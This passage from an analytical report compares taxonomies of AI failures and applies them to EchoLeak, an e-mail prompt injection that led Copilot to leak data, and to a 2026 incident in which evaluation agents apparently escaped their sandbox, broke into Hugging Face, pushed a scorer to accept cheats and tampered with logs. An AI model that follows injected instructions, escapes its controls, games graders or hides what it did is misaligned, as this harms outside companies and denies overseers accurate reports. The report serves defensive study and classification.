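Vassilev and colleagues list techniques under each goal. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content, such as a web page or an e-mail, that the model will read while working for someone else. They list this technique under availability, integrity and privacy, and explain that attackers can use one technique for several goals. The index gives it the same number under all three, so a team that counts by number will count each attack once. But model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has separate numbers under availability,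 integrity and supply chain, so a team counting those attacks has to decide which heading applies. NIST's web page for the taxonomy records an error on the first page of the index, so the numbering may change.

The taxonomy is meant as a starting point and is not exhaustive. It deliberately leaves out two large areas: failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, and ordinary cyberattacks on the computers that an AI system runs on.

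The Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the most critical risks for applications built on large language models:

1. prompt injection: input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend;
2. sensitive information disclosure: the system exposes confidential data through an unauthorized channel;
3. excessive agency: the system has so many functions, permissions or so much autonomy that bad output from the model can cause damage;
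4. supply chain: components from elsewhere are untrustworthy;
5. data and model poisoning: somebody tampers with the training data or the model;
6. unbounded consumption: uncontrolled use runs up costs, blocks the service or lets someone clone the model;
7. misinformation: wrong or misleading output is credible enough to influence a decision or an automated process;
8. hidden context exposure: outsiders can read instructions and other material that the developer kept out of sight;
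9. vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the databases from which a system retrieves text;
10. improper output handling: other software uses the model's output unsafely, for instance by automatically fetching a link in it.

The classes in the OWASP LLM Top 10 aren't mutually exclusive. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection can lead to sensitive information disclosure, so one event can easily belong to both classes. The list is also incomplete because it leaves out any risk ranked below tenth. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2025 edition dropped model theft as a class, though unbounded consumption still covers part of it, the cloning of models. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, first published in December 2025, which includes goal hijacking and rogue agents. The LLM list covers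 the model as a component, while the agent list covers it as an actor. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP considers neither list complete on its own.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents it as a continuation of earlier catalogues, including one that Microsoft built with MITRE. It separated failures that only agents can have, such as agent compromise, from older failures that agents make worse, such as cross-domain prompt injection, which is Microsoft's name for the indirect kind. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven classes:

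- agentic supply chain compromise: an outside component, such as a plugin, gives the agent harmful instructions in ordinary language;
- goal hijacking: instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent's goal without taking over the agent;
- inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent lies to another about its identity or permissions;
- visual attack on a computer use agent: something on the screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent;
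- session context contamination: data that an adversary supplies early in a session biases later steps;
- MCP or plugin abuse: attacks on the protocols that connect agents to outside tools;
- capability or architecture disclosure: the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask a person.

A plugin whose description contains malicious instructions fits both the supply chain class and the plugin class. Goal hijacking also overlaps with agent compromise. Microsoft separated them because the taxonomy's first edition did not sufficiently distinguish the mechanism of a compromise from the objective behind it, but an attack can have both. On completeness, Microsoft calls the taxonomy a living document and expects the range of failures to keep growing.

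The last scheme sorts risks from every source. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collect 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks, because people were using one word for different problems and different words for the same one. MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives the values for three of the repository's axes:

| Axis | Values |
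|---|---|
| Entity | AI, if a decision or action by an AI system caused the risk; human; other |
| Intent | Intentional, if the outcome was an expected one from pursuing a goal; unintentional, if it was unexpected; other |
| Timing | Pre-deployment; post-deployment, after the model has been trained and deployed; other |

The axes allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, only eight of which do not include "other". Every risk has a place because "other" covers ambiguous or unspecified cases. The repository also classifies risks by subject into seven domains, including discrimination and misinformation.

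### An e-mail with instructions for the assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's e-mails and documents. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an e-mail containing instructions that Copilot would follow. Copilot collected data from beyond that e-mail and put it into a request that the sender could observe. Nobody at the company had to click anything. Researchers named the flaw EchoLeak. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed it and reported no known use of it against customers.

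In their vulnerability records, Microsoft and NVD both classify the flaw as information disclosure, but Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and NVD at 7.5. "Information disclosure" names the consequence, although MITRE asks publishers to label the root cause. In the table below, the information disclosure label corresponds to the customer's row. The other entries are this report's own. They apply each scheme's definitions to the published facts, and another analyst might fill some of them in differently. The Microsoft column uses the seven new classes and the eight older ones that the 2026 update mentions.

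| Side | What went wrong | NIST | OWASP | Microsoft | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It took text in an e-mail for an instruction | Indirect prompt injection, integrity | Prompt injection | Cross-domain prompt injection | AI, unintentional |
| Developer (Microsoft) | The assistant could reach private data and also send requests outside | Indirect prompt injection, privacy | Excessive agency, improper output handling | Cross-domain prompt injection | Human, unintentional |
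| Evaluator (Aim Security) | A message redirected the assistant with no person involved | Indirect prompt injection, integrity and privacy | Prompt injection | Goal hijacking, human-in-the-loop bypass | Human, intentional |
| Victim (a customer) | Confidential data left the company | Indirect prompt injection, privacy | Sensitive information disclosure | None that names the loss | Human, intentional |

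EchoLeak fits four of OWASP's ten classes. Excessive agency is the weakest fit, since an assistant that searches a company's documents needs access to them. The other three describe different parts of one chain, much like the conditions in Bishop's 1999 model. The leak would have failed if Copilot had ignored instructions in e-mails or had no way to send data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the flaw as a combination of the attacker's e-mail, Copilot's access, its tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send data out.

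It is also debatable whether EchoLeak belongs under "human-in-the-loop bypass". Under that heading, Microsoft's red team discusses attacks that ran from an outside input to a serious result with no human action after someone first started the agent, and EchoLeak resembles them. But a bypass normally requires an approval step, and there was none if Copilot was allowed to make such requests without approval.

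NIST's taxonomy does best because it records the technique separately from the attacker's goal. The technique is the same from every viewpoint, but the goal varies between integrity and privacy. Vassilev and colleagues recognise this when they describe an attacker who makes a model obtain and then leak a user's information as blending the two. The MIT axes do less well. In all four rows, the flaw arose after deployment, but the entity and the intent depend on whether the classifier starts with the sender, the assistant or its designers. Landwehr's scheme had much the same trouble with the origin of the xterm and fingerd flaws.

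### A test that reached another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on several of its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls that kept them off the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased internal model did most of this.

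OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents did and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the main figures from that report. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they sent each other over 70,000 messages through an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

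The incident received several public labels within weeks. OpenAI (2026) first announced a "security incident during model evaluation". By late August, the news site CyberScoop was reporting that OpenAI had concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers want) as of security. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) adds a third label in its title. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on what staff missed beforehand.

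None of these labels is a class in the four schemes. The table applies the OWASP and MIT definitions to the published facts.

| Side | What went wrong | OWASP | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The agents left the environment of their test | Excessive agency, or "rogue agents" on the separate list for agents | AI, intentional, pre-deployment |
| Developer (OpenAI) | Agents with reduced safeguards could reach shared infrastructure, and staff missed warnings | Excessive agency | Human, unintentional, pre-deployment |
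| Evaluator (OpenAI's testers) | The agents tried to make the scorer accept cheats | Misinformation | AI, intentional, pre-deployment |
| Victim (Hugging Face) | Intruders got into its systems | None | AI, intentional, other |

The evaluator's row relies on OWASP's broad definition of misinformation, which includes misleading output that is credible enough to influence an automated process. A fake solution that fools an automatic scorer meets that definition, though someone looking for it would be unlikely to look under "misinformation" first.

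The table has no NIST column because every cell would be empty. The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers attacks that people make on AI systems to subvert them. Here the AI systems attacked ordinary computers, and no outsider had tampered with the AI systems. Most of the classes in Microsoft's update also assume an adversary who manipulates the agent. Goal hijacking looks closest, but Microsoft defines it by hostile instructions, and the agents here seem to have got their goal from the test itself. The July break-in, one of the best-documented AI failures so far, has no obvious place in either taxonomy.

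From Hugging Face's side, the incident is easier to classify with a much older scheme, Howard's 1997 chain. Somebody exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access, which is as clear a case as any in the CERT records. The chain has trouble only at its ends, with the attackers and their objectives. All six of Howard's kinds of attacker are human, and he listed "autonomous agents", such as viruses and worms, among the tools. If the agents were tools, somebody must have been using them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not send them there. His four objectives don't include a better test result either, unless that counts as "challenge or status". Howard seldom knew an attacker's objective, but here the investigators could read much of the attackers' reasoning, and the objective still doesn't clearly fit any of his classes.

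The timing entry for the victim also depends on the meaning of "deployed". OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the work, which suggests pre-deployment. Yet the model was acting on another company's live systems and affected people who had never agreed to a test. MIT's definition of post-deployment requires a model that developers have both trained and deployed, so someone classifying the incident from Hugging Face's side might reasonably choose "other". Incidents during testing need a clear timing entry just as much, since someone may want to know how often harm comes from models that the public can't yet use.

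### No written requirement, and a disputed motive

Landwehr and his colleagues had trouble determining when flaws were introduced if they couldn't see the specification. A language model may not have a complete one. Copilot clearly broke a requirement when it let an outsider obtain private data, but it is much harder to say which rule it broke when it followed the e-mail. An assistant that helps with correspondence has to act on some of what correspondents write, such as a request for a meeting, and nobody can list in advance every sentence it should obey. Vassilev and colleagues trace the problem to the models' design, in which data and instructions arrive through the same channel. OWASP's definition of prompt injection refers to what the application's developer intended. That works for EchoLeak, where Microsoft obviously did not intend the leak, but it makes the classification of less obvious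 cases depend on the developer's intentions.

The Hugging Face break-in has a version of this problem that old software rarely had. A cybersecurity evaluation is partly meant to test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses, so exploiting one is a success inside the test but a breach outside it, and the agents had to recognise that boundary. OpenAI says their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", a judgement that requires a fairly definite account of those goals. OpenAI also says in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. The company therefore had a working standard for such behaviour but did not fully apply it in the test.

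The models' intent is no clearer. In July OpenAI said its models had acted without malice and only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, named ExploitGym, and might not have considered this cheating. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do.

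The August investigation describes less innocent behavior. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that the agents found a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scorer accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's summary, the reconstructed motive for the attack was to understand how the scorer worked. A copy of the report on the forum LessWrong quotes one agent that described another agent's activity as malicious and declined to take part.

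These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different outcomes. The agents expected to get into systems they weren't authorized to use, so the access was intentional on MIT's definition, whether or not they meant any harm. Any damage to Hugging Face may have been unintentional. Landwehr's division between malicious and non-malicious intent would separate the two, but the classification would then depend on what "malicious" means. An agent that knowingly tricks its testers and tampers with logs is not acting in good faith toward them, even if it bears no ill will toward the company whose servers it uses.

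Landwehr's team could only guess what mkdir's programmer had intended. The agents left a written record of their reasoning, which should make intent easier to establish, but noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Some of the evidence may therefore be false, which is a worse problem than the gaps in Howard's records. A classifier who relies on what agents write about their motives has to check it against what they did.

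Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI restricted the outside investigation to events from 7 to 13 July. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in, and Axios reports that the agents also got into other companies' environments. The dates covered determine whether this counts as one incident or several, a question Howard also faced with the CERT summaries. They also affect which root cause an investigation can find. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR thinks a full investigation should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address that. METR expects this to take weeks or months. Until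 then, a scheme that sorts failures by root cause would have to leave the Hugging Face case unclassified or accept a provisional answer.

### When a failure is new

People often call AI failures new, and whether they are right can depend on how specifically they describe the failure. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the Copilot flaw, calls it in its title the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production LLM system. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so "real-world" can only mean that the exploit worked against a real product. "Zero-click" separates it from an older flaw in the same product. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), someone found in February 2024 that an e-mail could make Copilot collect information from a user's inbox and hide it in a link, but the user had to click it. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

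| Description of the failure | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Software treats data as instructions | SQL injection, which is decades old |
| Text from a third party redirects a language model | Research demonstrations against chatbots |
| An e-mail makes Microsoft 365 Copilot expose a user's data | The flaw from February 2024 |
| An e-mail does this without a click from the user | None, if the title of *EchoLeak* is right |

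The comparison with SQL injection comes from Vassilev and colleagues, who describe a similar underlying flaw in both.

The pattern is general. Let f(x) be the class of failure x at some level of detail, and call x new at that level if

f(x) ≠ f(y) for every earlier failure y.

If each detailed class lies inside one broader class, a failure that is new at the broad level is also new at every more detailed level, because any earlier failure in the same detailed class would also be in the same broad class. But a failure can be new at a detailed level without being new at the broad one, and with enough detail every failure is new. Someone who calls a failure a new kind has therefore said very little unless they also name the scheme and the level.

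Comparing the four schemes also shows that a failure new to one may already be at least partly covered by another. Microsoft added capability or architecture disclosure as a new class in June 2026, but Vassilev and colleagues already had a class for extracting a system's hidden instructions in March 2025, and OWASP's 2025 list had one for leaking them. Microsoft's reason for the addition is that such a leak from a chatbot mostly hurts its owner's reputation, while an attacker can learn from an agent's leak which tools to target. The new class therefore reflects a new consequence of a known act. Microsoft also says that visual attacks had no meaningful precedent in its own first edition. Vassilev and colleagues had already described attackers who hide instructions in parts of a document that people don't see, though not on the screen of an agent that operates a computer.

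Splitting a class can also add a failure mode to a taxonomy when no new kind of failure has occurred. Before June 2026, an attack that quietly redirected an agent's goal would have been classified as agent compromise, but afterwards it had its own class. The later edition's seven additional failure modes therefore don't mean that agents fail in seven more ways. Some of the additions do follow a real change. Microsoft argues that attackers could not poison the descriptions of agents' tools before agents began to read them. That makes the method new, but not supply chain attacks in general.

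The Hugging Face break-in is a familiar kind of incident if classed as unauthorized access, but new, or nearly so, if classed as an attack on an outside company by AI agents that organised themselves during a test. An intermediate class, agents escaping their test environments, is more interesting for a developer. If agents had been escaping since May, the July attack was a larger instance of a kind that OpenAI's staff could already have recognised. Axios reported that OpenAI missed warning signs, which suggests that having a class for such escapes, and someone monitoring it, might have been more useful than classifying the attack correctly afterwards.

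### Lists for planning tests

The schemes' makers can fairly reply to most of this that they never promised to put each failure in exactly one class, and their purposes don't require it. Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. Microsoft advises a team to take each class in turn and ask whether the failure can occur in its system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. OWASP wants to help teams set priorities, and Vassilev and colleagues want to give them a common vocabulary.

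Overlap between classes may even help with planning. A team that tested for all four OWASP classes that fit EchoLeak would check whether its assistant follows instructions in e-mails, how much private data it can reach, whether confidential data can get out, and what other software does with links in its answers. Each test could reveal a weakness that the others miss. OpenAI's plan after the break-in is similarly broad, covering the security of its research infrastructure, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, the training and auditing of the models, and incident response. A rule that required OpenAI to classify the incident under only one of these would have been a poor guide to the repairs.

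Overlapping categories also suit attacks that combine techniques. Microsoft's red team often found cross-domain prompt injection together with memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants content in the agent's long-term memory. That content can affect every later session that retrieves it. A tester who thought of the two as alternatives might try each alone and miss the combination.

In a related attack, researchers again used hidden instructions in an e-mail, this time to make ChatGPT's research assistant, connected to a Gmail account, find sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address. The request left from the service's own computers, so the user's browser and the monitoring tools on a company's machines might have recorded nothing. As in the classification by Killourhy and colleagues, what a defender can see depends on the sensor. A planner should also consider more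 than one point of view, because the company might see no incident to classify while the service's operator could have a complete record of one.

The reply is much weaker when a taxonomy's makers count incidents themselves. For the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP gave practitioners' votes three-quarters of the weight and recorded incidents the remaining quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers that identified 6,639 as detailed enough to sort, leaving out 1,075, or about 14 per cent. Voters put prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on the incident record alone. OWASP explains that companies work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record.

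This explanation is plausible, but a counting rule could produce a similar gap. Suppose an injected instruction led to a leak in 40 of 100 incidents, another 10 were leaks with no injection, and the other 50 involved neither.

| Rule | Prompt injection | Sensitive information disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Count each incident by how it began | 40 | 10 |
| Count each incident by its result | 0 | 50 |
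| Count every class that applies | 40 | 50 |

EchoLeak's public records would make the second rule easier to apply, because they describe an information disclosure. An incident database that records harms more often than methods will make injection look rare even if nobody is defending against it. The reverse error is also possible. OWASP presents its test against thousands of real incidents as a way to refine priorities, but the choice of rule matters at least as much for that purpose as the number of incidents.

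Counting has a similar effect on the MIT axes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, lists MIT's scheme among its taxonomies. A doubtful value for intent does little damage when it describes one risk in a research repository, but it matters more in a table of incidents by year. There, the Hugging Face case could count as an intentional harm by AI or an unintentional harm by humans, depending on which company's account the person entering it had read.

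## A taxonomy of multi-agent failures with measured agreement

The agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated well on something nobody had asked them to do, but groups of agents also fail at ordinary work. In a multi-agent system, a developer gives several language models different roles, such as planner, programmer and tester, and lets them exchange messages until they finish a task. Pan, Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, point out that such systems do hardly better than a single agent on popular benchmarks. Cemri and colleagues then published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) and, unlike Howard and Krsul, measured how often different people apply the scheme in the same way.

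### From transcripts to fourteen modes

Pan and colleagues looked for the reasons in the systems' traces, which are complete records of what each agent wrote and did. Four experts read traces from five popular systems working on more than 150 tasks. They named failures as they found them, without starting from an existing list, and arrived at 18 failure modes in four groups. MAST, the later version, has 14 modes in three groups:

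- system design: agents disobey the task's instructions, disobey their own role, repeat steps, lose the history of the conversation, or don't know when to stop;
- misalignment between agents: they restart the conversation and lose its context, fail to ask for clarification, drift away from the task, withhold information, ignore another agent's input, or act differently from their stated reasoning;
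- task verification: they stop too early, check the result incompletely or not at all, or check it wrongly.

A failure here is any run that doesn't achieve the task's objectives. This is easier to judge than a flaw under Landwehr's definition, which depends on security requirements, because a benchmark task usually comes with a way to check the answer.

The researchers used disagreement to edit the classes. Annotators labelled the same runs separately, discussed the labels on which they differed, and rewrote, merged or dropped definitions before trying again. Three annotators who independently labelled 15 runs reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. (Kappa compares two people, so a figure for three is presumably an average over the pairs.)

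Cemri and colleagues also had a language model apply the failure modes, which let them label more than 1,600 runs from seven systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, quotes their finding that this automatic annotator matched the experts' labels with 94 per cent accuracy and a kappa of 0.77.

### What the two kappas measure

The annotator's two figures make it possible to estimate how many modes a typical run has. Rearranging the definition of kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

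pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.94 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.74.

Chance agreement this high makes sense if accuracy counts yes-or-no answers, one for each mode in each run, because most of the answers will be "no". If the model and the experts each answer "yes" with frequency q, then

q² + (1 − q)² ≈ 0.74,

so q is about 0.15. That is a little over two of the 14 modes per run, or between about 1.9 and 2.5 if we allow for rounding in the published figures. For 100 runs, the 1,400 answers would divide roughly as follows.

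| | Model says the mode is present | Model says it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Experts say it is present | 174 | 42 |
| Experts say it is absent | 42 | 1,142 |

On these numbers, the model finds about four in five of the modes that the experts find, and about one in five of the modes it reports is one the experts didn't see. That agreement is useful, but less impressive than 94 per cent sounds, because a program that never reported any mode would score about 85 per cent on the same test. If the disagreements were independent, the model and the experts would choose exactly the same modes for only about 42 per cent of runs.

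The human annotators' kappa of 0.88 is higher, but it comes from 15 runs. If those runs had modes at the same rate, each annotator marked about 32 modes in total across 14 definitions, so some modes may have come up once or not at all. When a mode never occurs, agreement that it is absent doesn't show whether its definition is clear. The kappa is therefore much better evidence for the scheme as a whole than for any single mode, and a developer would most want separate evidence for the rare modes.

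The annotators also knew the definitions well. Like the colleagues in the online shop example, people who have argued over difficult runs may agree about cases the written rules don't settle, because they remember how they resolved similar ones. Some of that understanding will have gone into the rewritten definitions, where an outsider can use it, but some may not have.

### Several modes in one run

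Agreement on each mode doesn't require the modes to be mutually exclusive, and an average of two modes per run suggests that they often aren't. Suppose a user asks three agents for a Friday train ticket under £50. The first agent finds a £45 fare that requires a discount card, but passes on only the price. The second reaches a form with a field for the card's number, leaves it blank and buys a ticket for £68. The third confirms that the ticket is for Friday and ends the run.

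This run fits at least four modes. The first agent withheld information, the second failed to ask for clarification, the third checked the result incompletely, and the system as a whole disobeyed the instruction about the price. The incomplete check is a separate mistake with its own fix. Withholding information and failing to ask are harder to separate because they describe the same missing exchange from each agent's side, much as the xterm flaw looked different from the program's side and the operating system's. Three careful annotators could mark all four modes and get a perfect kappa, but a reader could not tell from their labels how many things went wrong.

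One cause can also produce several modes. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for groups of agents, matches known causes of failure to MAST's modes. Indirect prompt injection, the technique behind EchoLeak, corresponds to at least five: disobeying the task, restarting the conversation, drifting from the goal, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Hallucination, in which a model invents something, corresponds to three, including drifting from the goal. So a developer who finds that half of all failed runs drift from the goal doesn't yet know whether injection or hallucination is the cause.

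MAST's categories mostly describe behaviour visible in the trace, whereas MITRE asks for root causes. This probably makes agreement easier to reach, but it leaves more of the diagnosis for later.

*Ask Your Advisor* uses MAST to assign each failed run one primary mode and reports additional modes separately. It gives 87.5 per cent exact agreement on the primary label and cites MAST's 94 per cent and 0.77 for reference. The percentages aren't directly comparable. Most of the 94 per cent comes from modes that both sides marked absent, while a primary label has to match one choice out of 14, so the 87.5 per cent may well be the better result.

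*Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It reduces MAST to four non-exclusive categories. After practising on examples with reference labels, three annotators with software backgrounds chose every category that applied, then one primary category, then the earliest step in the run where somebody could have intervened. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.62 for the primary category and 0.81 for the type of step at which the run failed. All three chose exactly the same step in 74 per cent of cases. They agreed more about where a run went wrong than about the main kind of mistake, just as Landwehr and his colleagues had marked fewer doubts about a flaw's location than about its origin.

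The kappa of 0.62 in *Repair or Resample?* is compatible with MAST's 0.88, because its annotators had to rank categories that could all apply and MAST's annotators did not. A fourth annotator then reviewed the three sets of answers and could overrule all of them, so one person decided the final labels, and the kappa measures only the agreement among the first three annotators.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the opposite approach and treats disagreement between annotators as information. Earlier work on such disagreement mostly studied subjects like hate speech, where people's values differ. The paper extends this work to technical diagnosis with a benchmark that records several views of each failure. This resembles the triple of classes that Bishop considered and rejected, but it may work better here because the benchmark doesn't need to add up the answers.

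### MAST on other systems

Cemri and colleagues did not claim that MAST covers every failure, and researchers who have applied it elsewhere have found gaps. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines groups of agents that estimate probabilities for markets. Two of its three worked cases fit MAST's groups. In the third, agents seeking a consensus anchored on a midpoint, a failure that "does not map cleanly to a single MAST entry". The paper puts it closest to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents converging on different interpretations of the same target. But MAST defines mode 2.4 as withholding information, and *LumiMAS* describes it the same way. Agents can interpret a target differently when none has withheld anything, so a reader who relied on the 2026 paper's description would label some runs differently from MAST's annotators. A high kappa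 within one project doesn't ensure that other people will summarise its definitions accurately.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to single agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its mapping shows which of MAST's distinctions require several agents.

| MAST mode | What happens to it with one agent |
|---|---|
| Disobeying the task's instructions | Kept |
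| Disobeying a role | Removed |
| Repeating steps | Split in two, according to whether the agent failed to replan or ignored feedback |
| Acting differently from stated reasoning | Split in two, as a mistake about what is on the screen or a mistake with a tool |
| Losing history, restarting the conversation, ignoring input, withholding information | Merged into one class, for losing track of the state of the task |
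| Not knowing when to stop, stopping too early | Merged into one class, for errors about when to end |

The splits matter for repairs because an agent that ignores feedback needs a different remedy from one that can't make a new plan. The last row shows an overlap within MAST. MAST puts "not knowing when to stop" under system design and "stopping too early" under task verification, yet an agent may stop too early because it doesn't know the condition for stopping. Classifying by group instead of mode, which removed some of the ambiguity in Aslam's scheme, would not help with such a run.

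MAST fits less well when agents belong to different owners and keep their data private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a separate taxonomy for them and calls its mapping to MAST "many-to-one and approximate". Some of its modes have no counterpart in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs. Three MAST modes (repeating steps, losing conversation history, and restarting the conversation) don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

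Failure modes that can't occur in some systems also distort comparisons. *Ask Your Advisor* notes that an agent can't ignore another agent's input unless the two communicate. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, consultations imposed from outside added many failures between agents, mostly ignored advice. A system whose agents never consulted each other would have no failures of that kind, but might still solve fewer tasks.

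The largest test of MAST's coverage is *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which builds a taxonomy of 65 failure types from published studies and from failures that developers reported on GitHub. It compares these types with MAST's modes and finds that 63 per cent of the GitHub failures and 67 per cent of those from the literature belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. Every MAST mode has at least one counterpart among the 65 types, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

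This criticism is weaker than the percentages suggest, because many GitHub reports concern building, connecting and maintaining software, while MAST's annotators read transcripts of runs. It is also unclear how reliably anyone can tell that a scheme has no place for an item. The researchers inspected 50 random failures individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, whereas matching types had implied 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, as broken down below.

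| | No place in MAST, by type | A place in MAST, by type |
|---|---|---|
| No place in MAST, by inspection | 29 | 10 |
| A place in MAST, by inspection | 4 | 7 |

Agreement by chance would be about 59 per cent, so the observed 72 per cent gives a kappa of only about 0.32. Agreement is low partly because one type may contain both failures that MAST can express and failures that it can't. Both methods still show that MAST leaves out most of these failures. Deciding whether a flaw fits none of the classes takes as much judgement as deciding which class it fits, and published kappas for a taxonomy's classes rarely measure agreement on that decision.

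Automatic annotators also vary in their judgments. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three more judge models the final answers of multi-agent systems and the correct answers, but not the full runs. It found that the judges could disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even with identical inputs and definitions. Some failures may also be hard to recognise from the last output, such as a run that never finishes, which is obvious while it is running. So we can't assume that a model reading only results would match the 0.77 measured for MAST's annotator, which read traces.

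### Agreement on AI incidents

Some studies of AI incidents have found very high labelling agreement. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 failures of services that run AI models for users into four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Two people labelled about a fifth of the incidents with a draft rulebook, settled their disagreements and refined the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. A second labelling of 31 incidents, about six from each engineer, agreed with the first about 90 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.89.

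The 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.75 to 1.00, is wide for a figure the study describes as almost perfect. Still, there are good reasons to expect high agreement. The scheme has only four classes, the rulebook covers how to choose between them, and production incidents leave technical records.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a perfect kappa of 1.00. Its author and one independent annotator sorted 20 AI incidents into six classes and agreed on all of them. The annotator received only the class definitions and incident descriptions, so this tests the written definitions better than a comparison among colleagues who have discussed them. But with only 20 incidents, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 83 per cent.

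The annotator also identified four of the 20 cases as structurally ambiguous. In two of them, a model had invented legal advice or citations, and somebody became liable for the result. One class covers the invention and another covers the liability, and both people chose the liability. In a third case, a Waymo self-driving car made an error in unusual lighting, and both chose a gap in the evaluation data because the description named that gap as the cause. They therefore classified the legal cases by consequence and the Waymo case by stated cause. The author takes the agreement as strong evidence that the taxonomy is "unambiguous enough to support consistent expert application". It is some evidence of repeatability, but a fifth of the incidents fit two classes, and the result doesn't explain why the two people resolved them in the same way. A third person who always labelled the cause would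 have disagreed with them about the legal cases.

Agreement was more modest in a larger sample. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children and had two coders independently label 150 of them. It measured their agreement before they discussed their differences, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that tolerates missing labels. Agreement was acceptable for the kind of harm and only moderate for the way the system failed. A likely reason is that incident reports normally describe who suffered and how, but their writers may have no access to the system. Classifying public incidents by harm is therefore likely to be more repeatable, though it is less useful to developers.

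All of these studies measured agreement on a fixed list of incidents. People who count incidents also have to agree on what belongs in the list, and the main public databases differ on this. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor. Both group news articles by event, but the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD requires an event that led to one of a specific set of harms. The OECD files events that could plausibly have led to such a harm separately, as hazards. If a delivery robot almost hits a cyclist, the first database can record an incident and the second a hazard, so two coders with a kappa of 1 would still report different totals if they used different databases.
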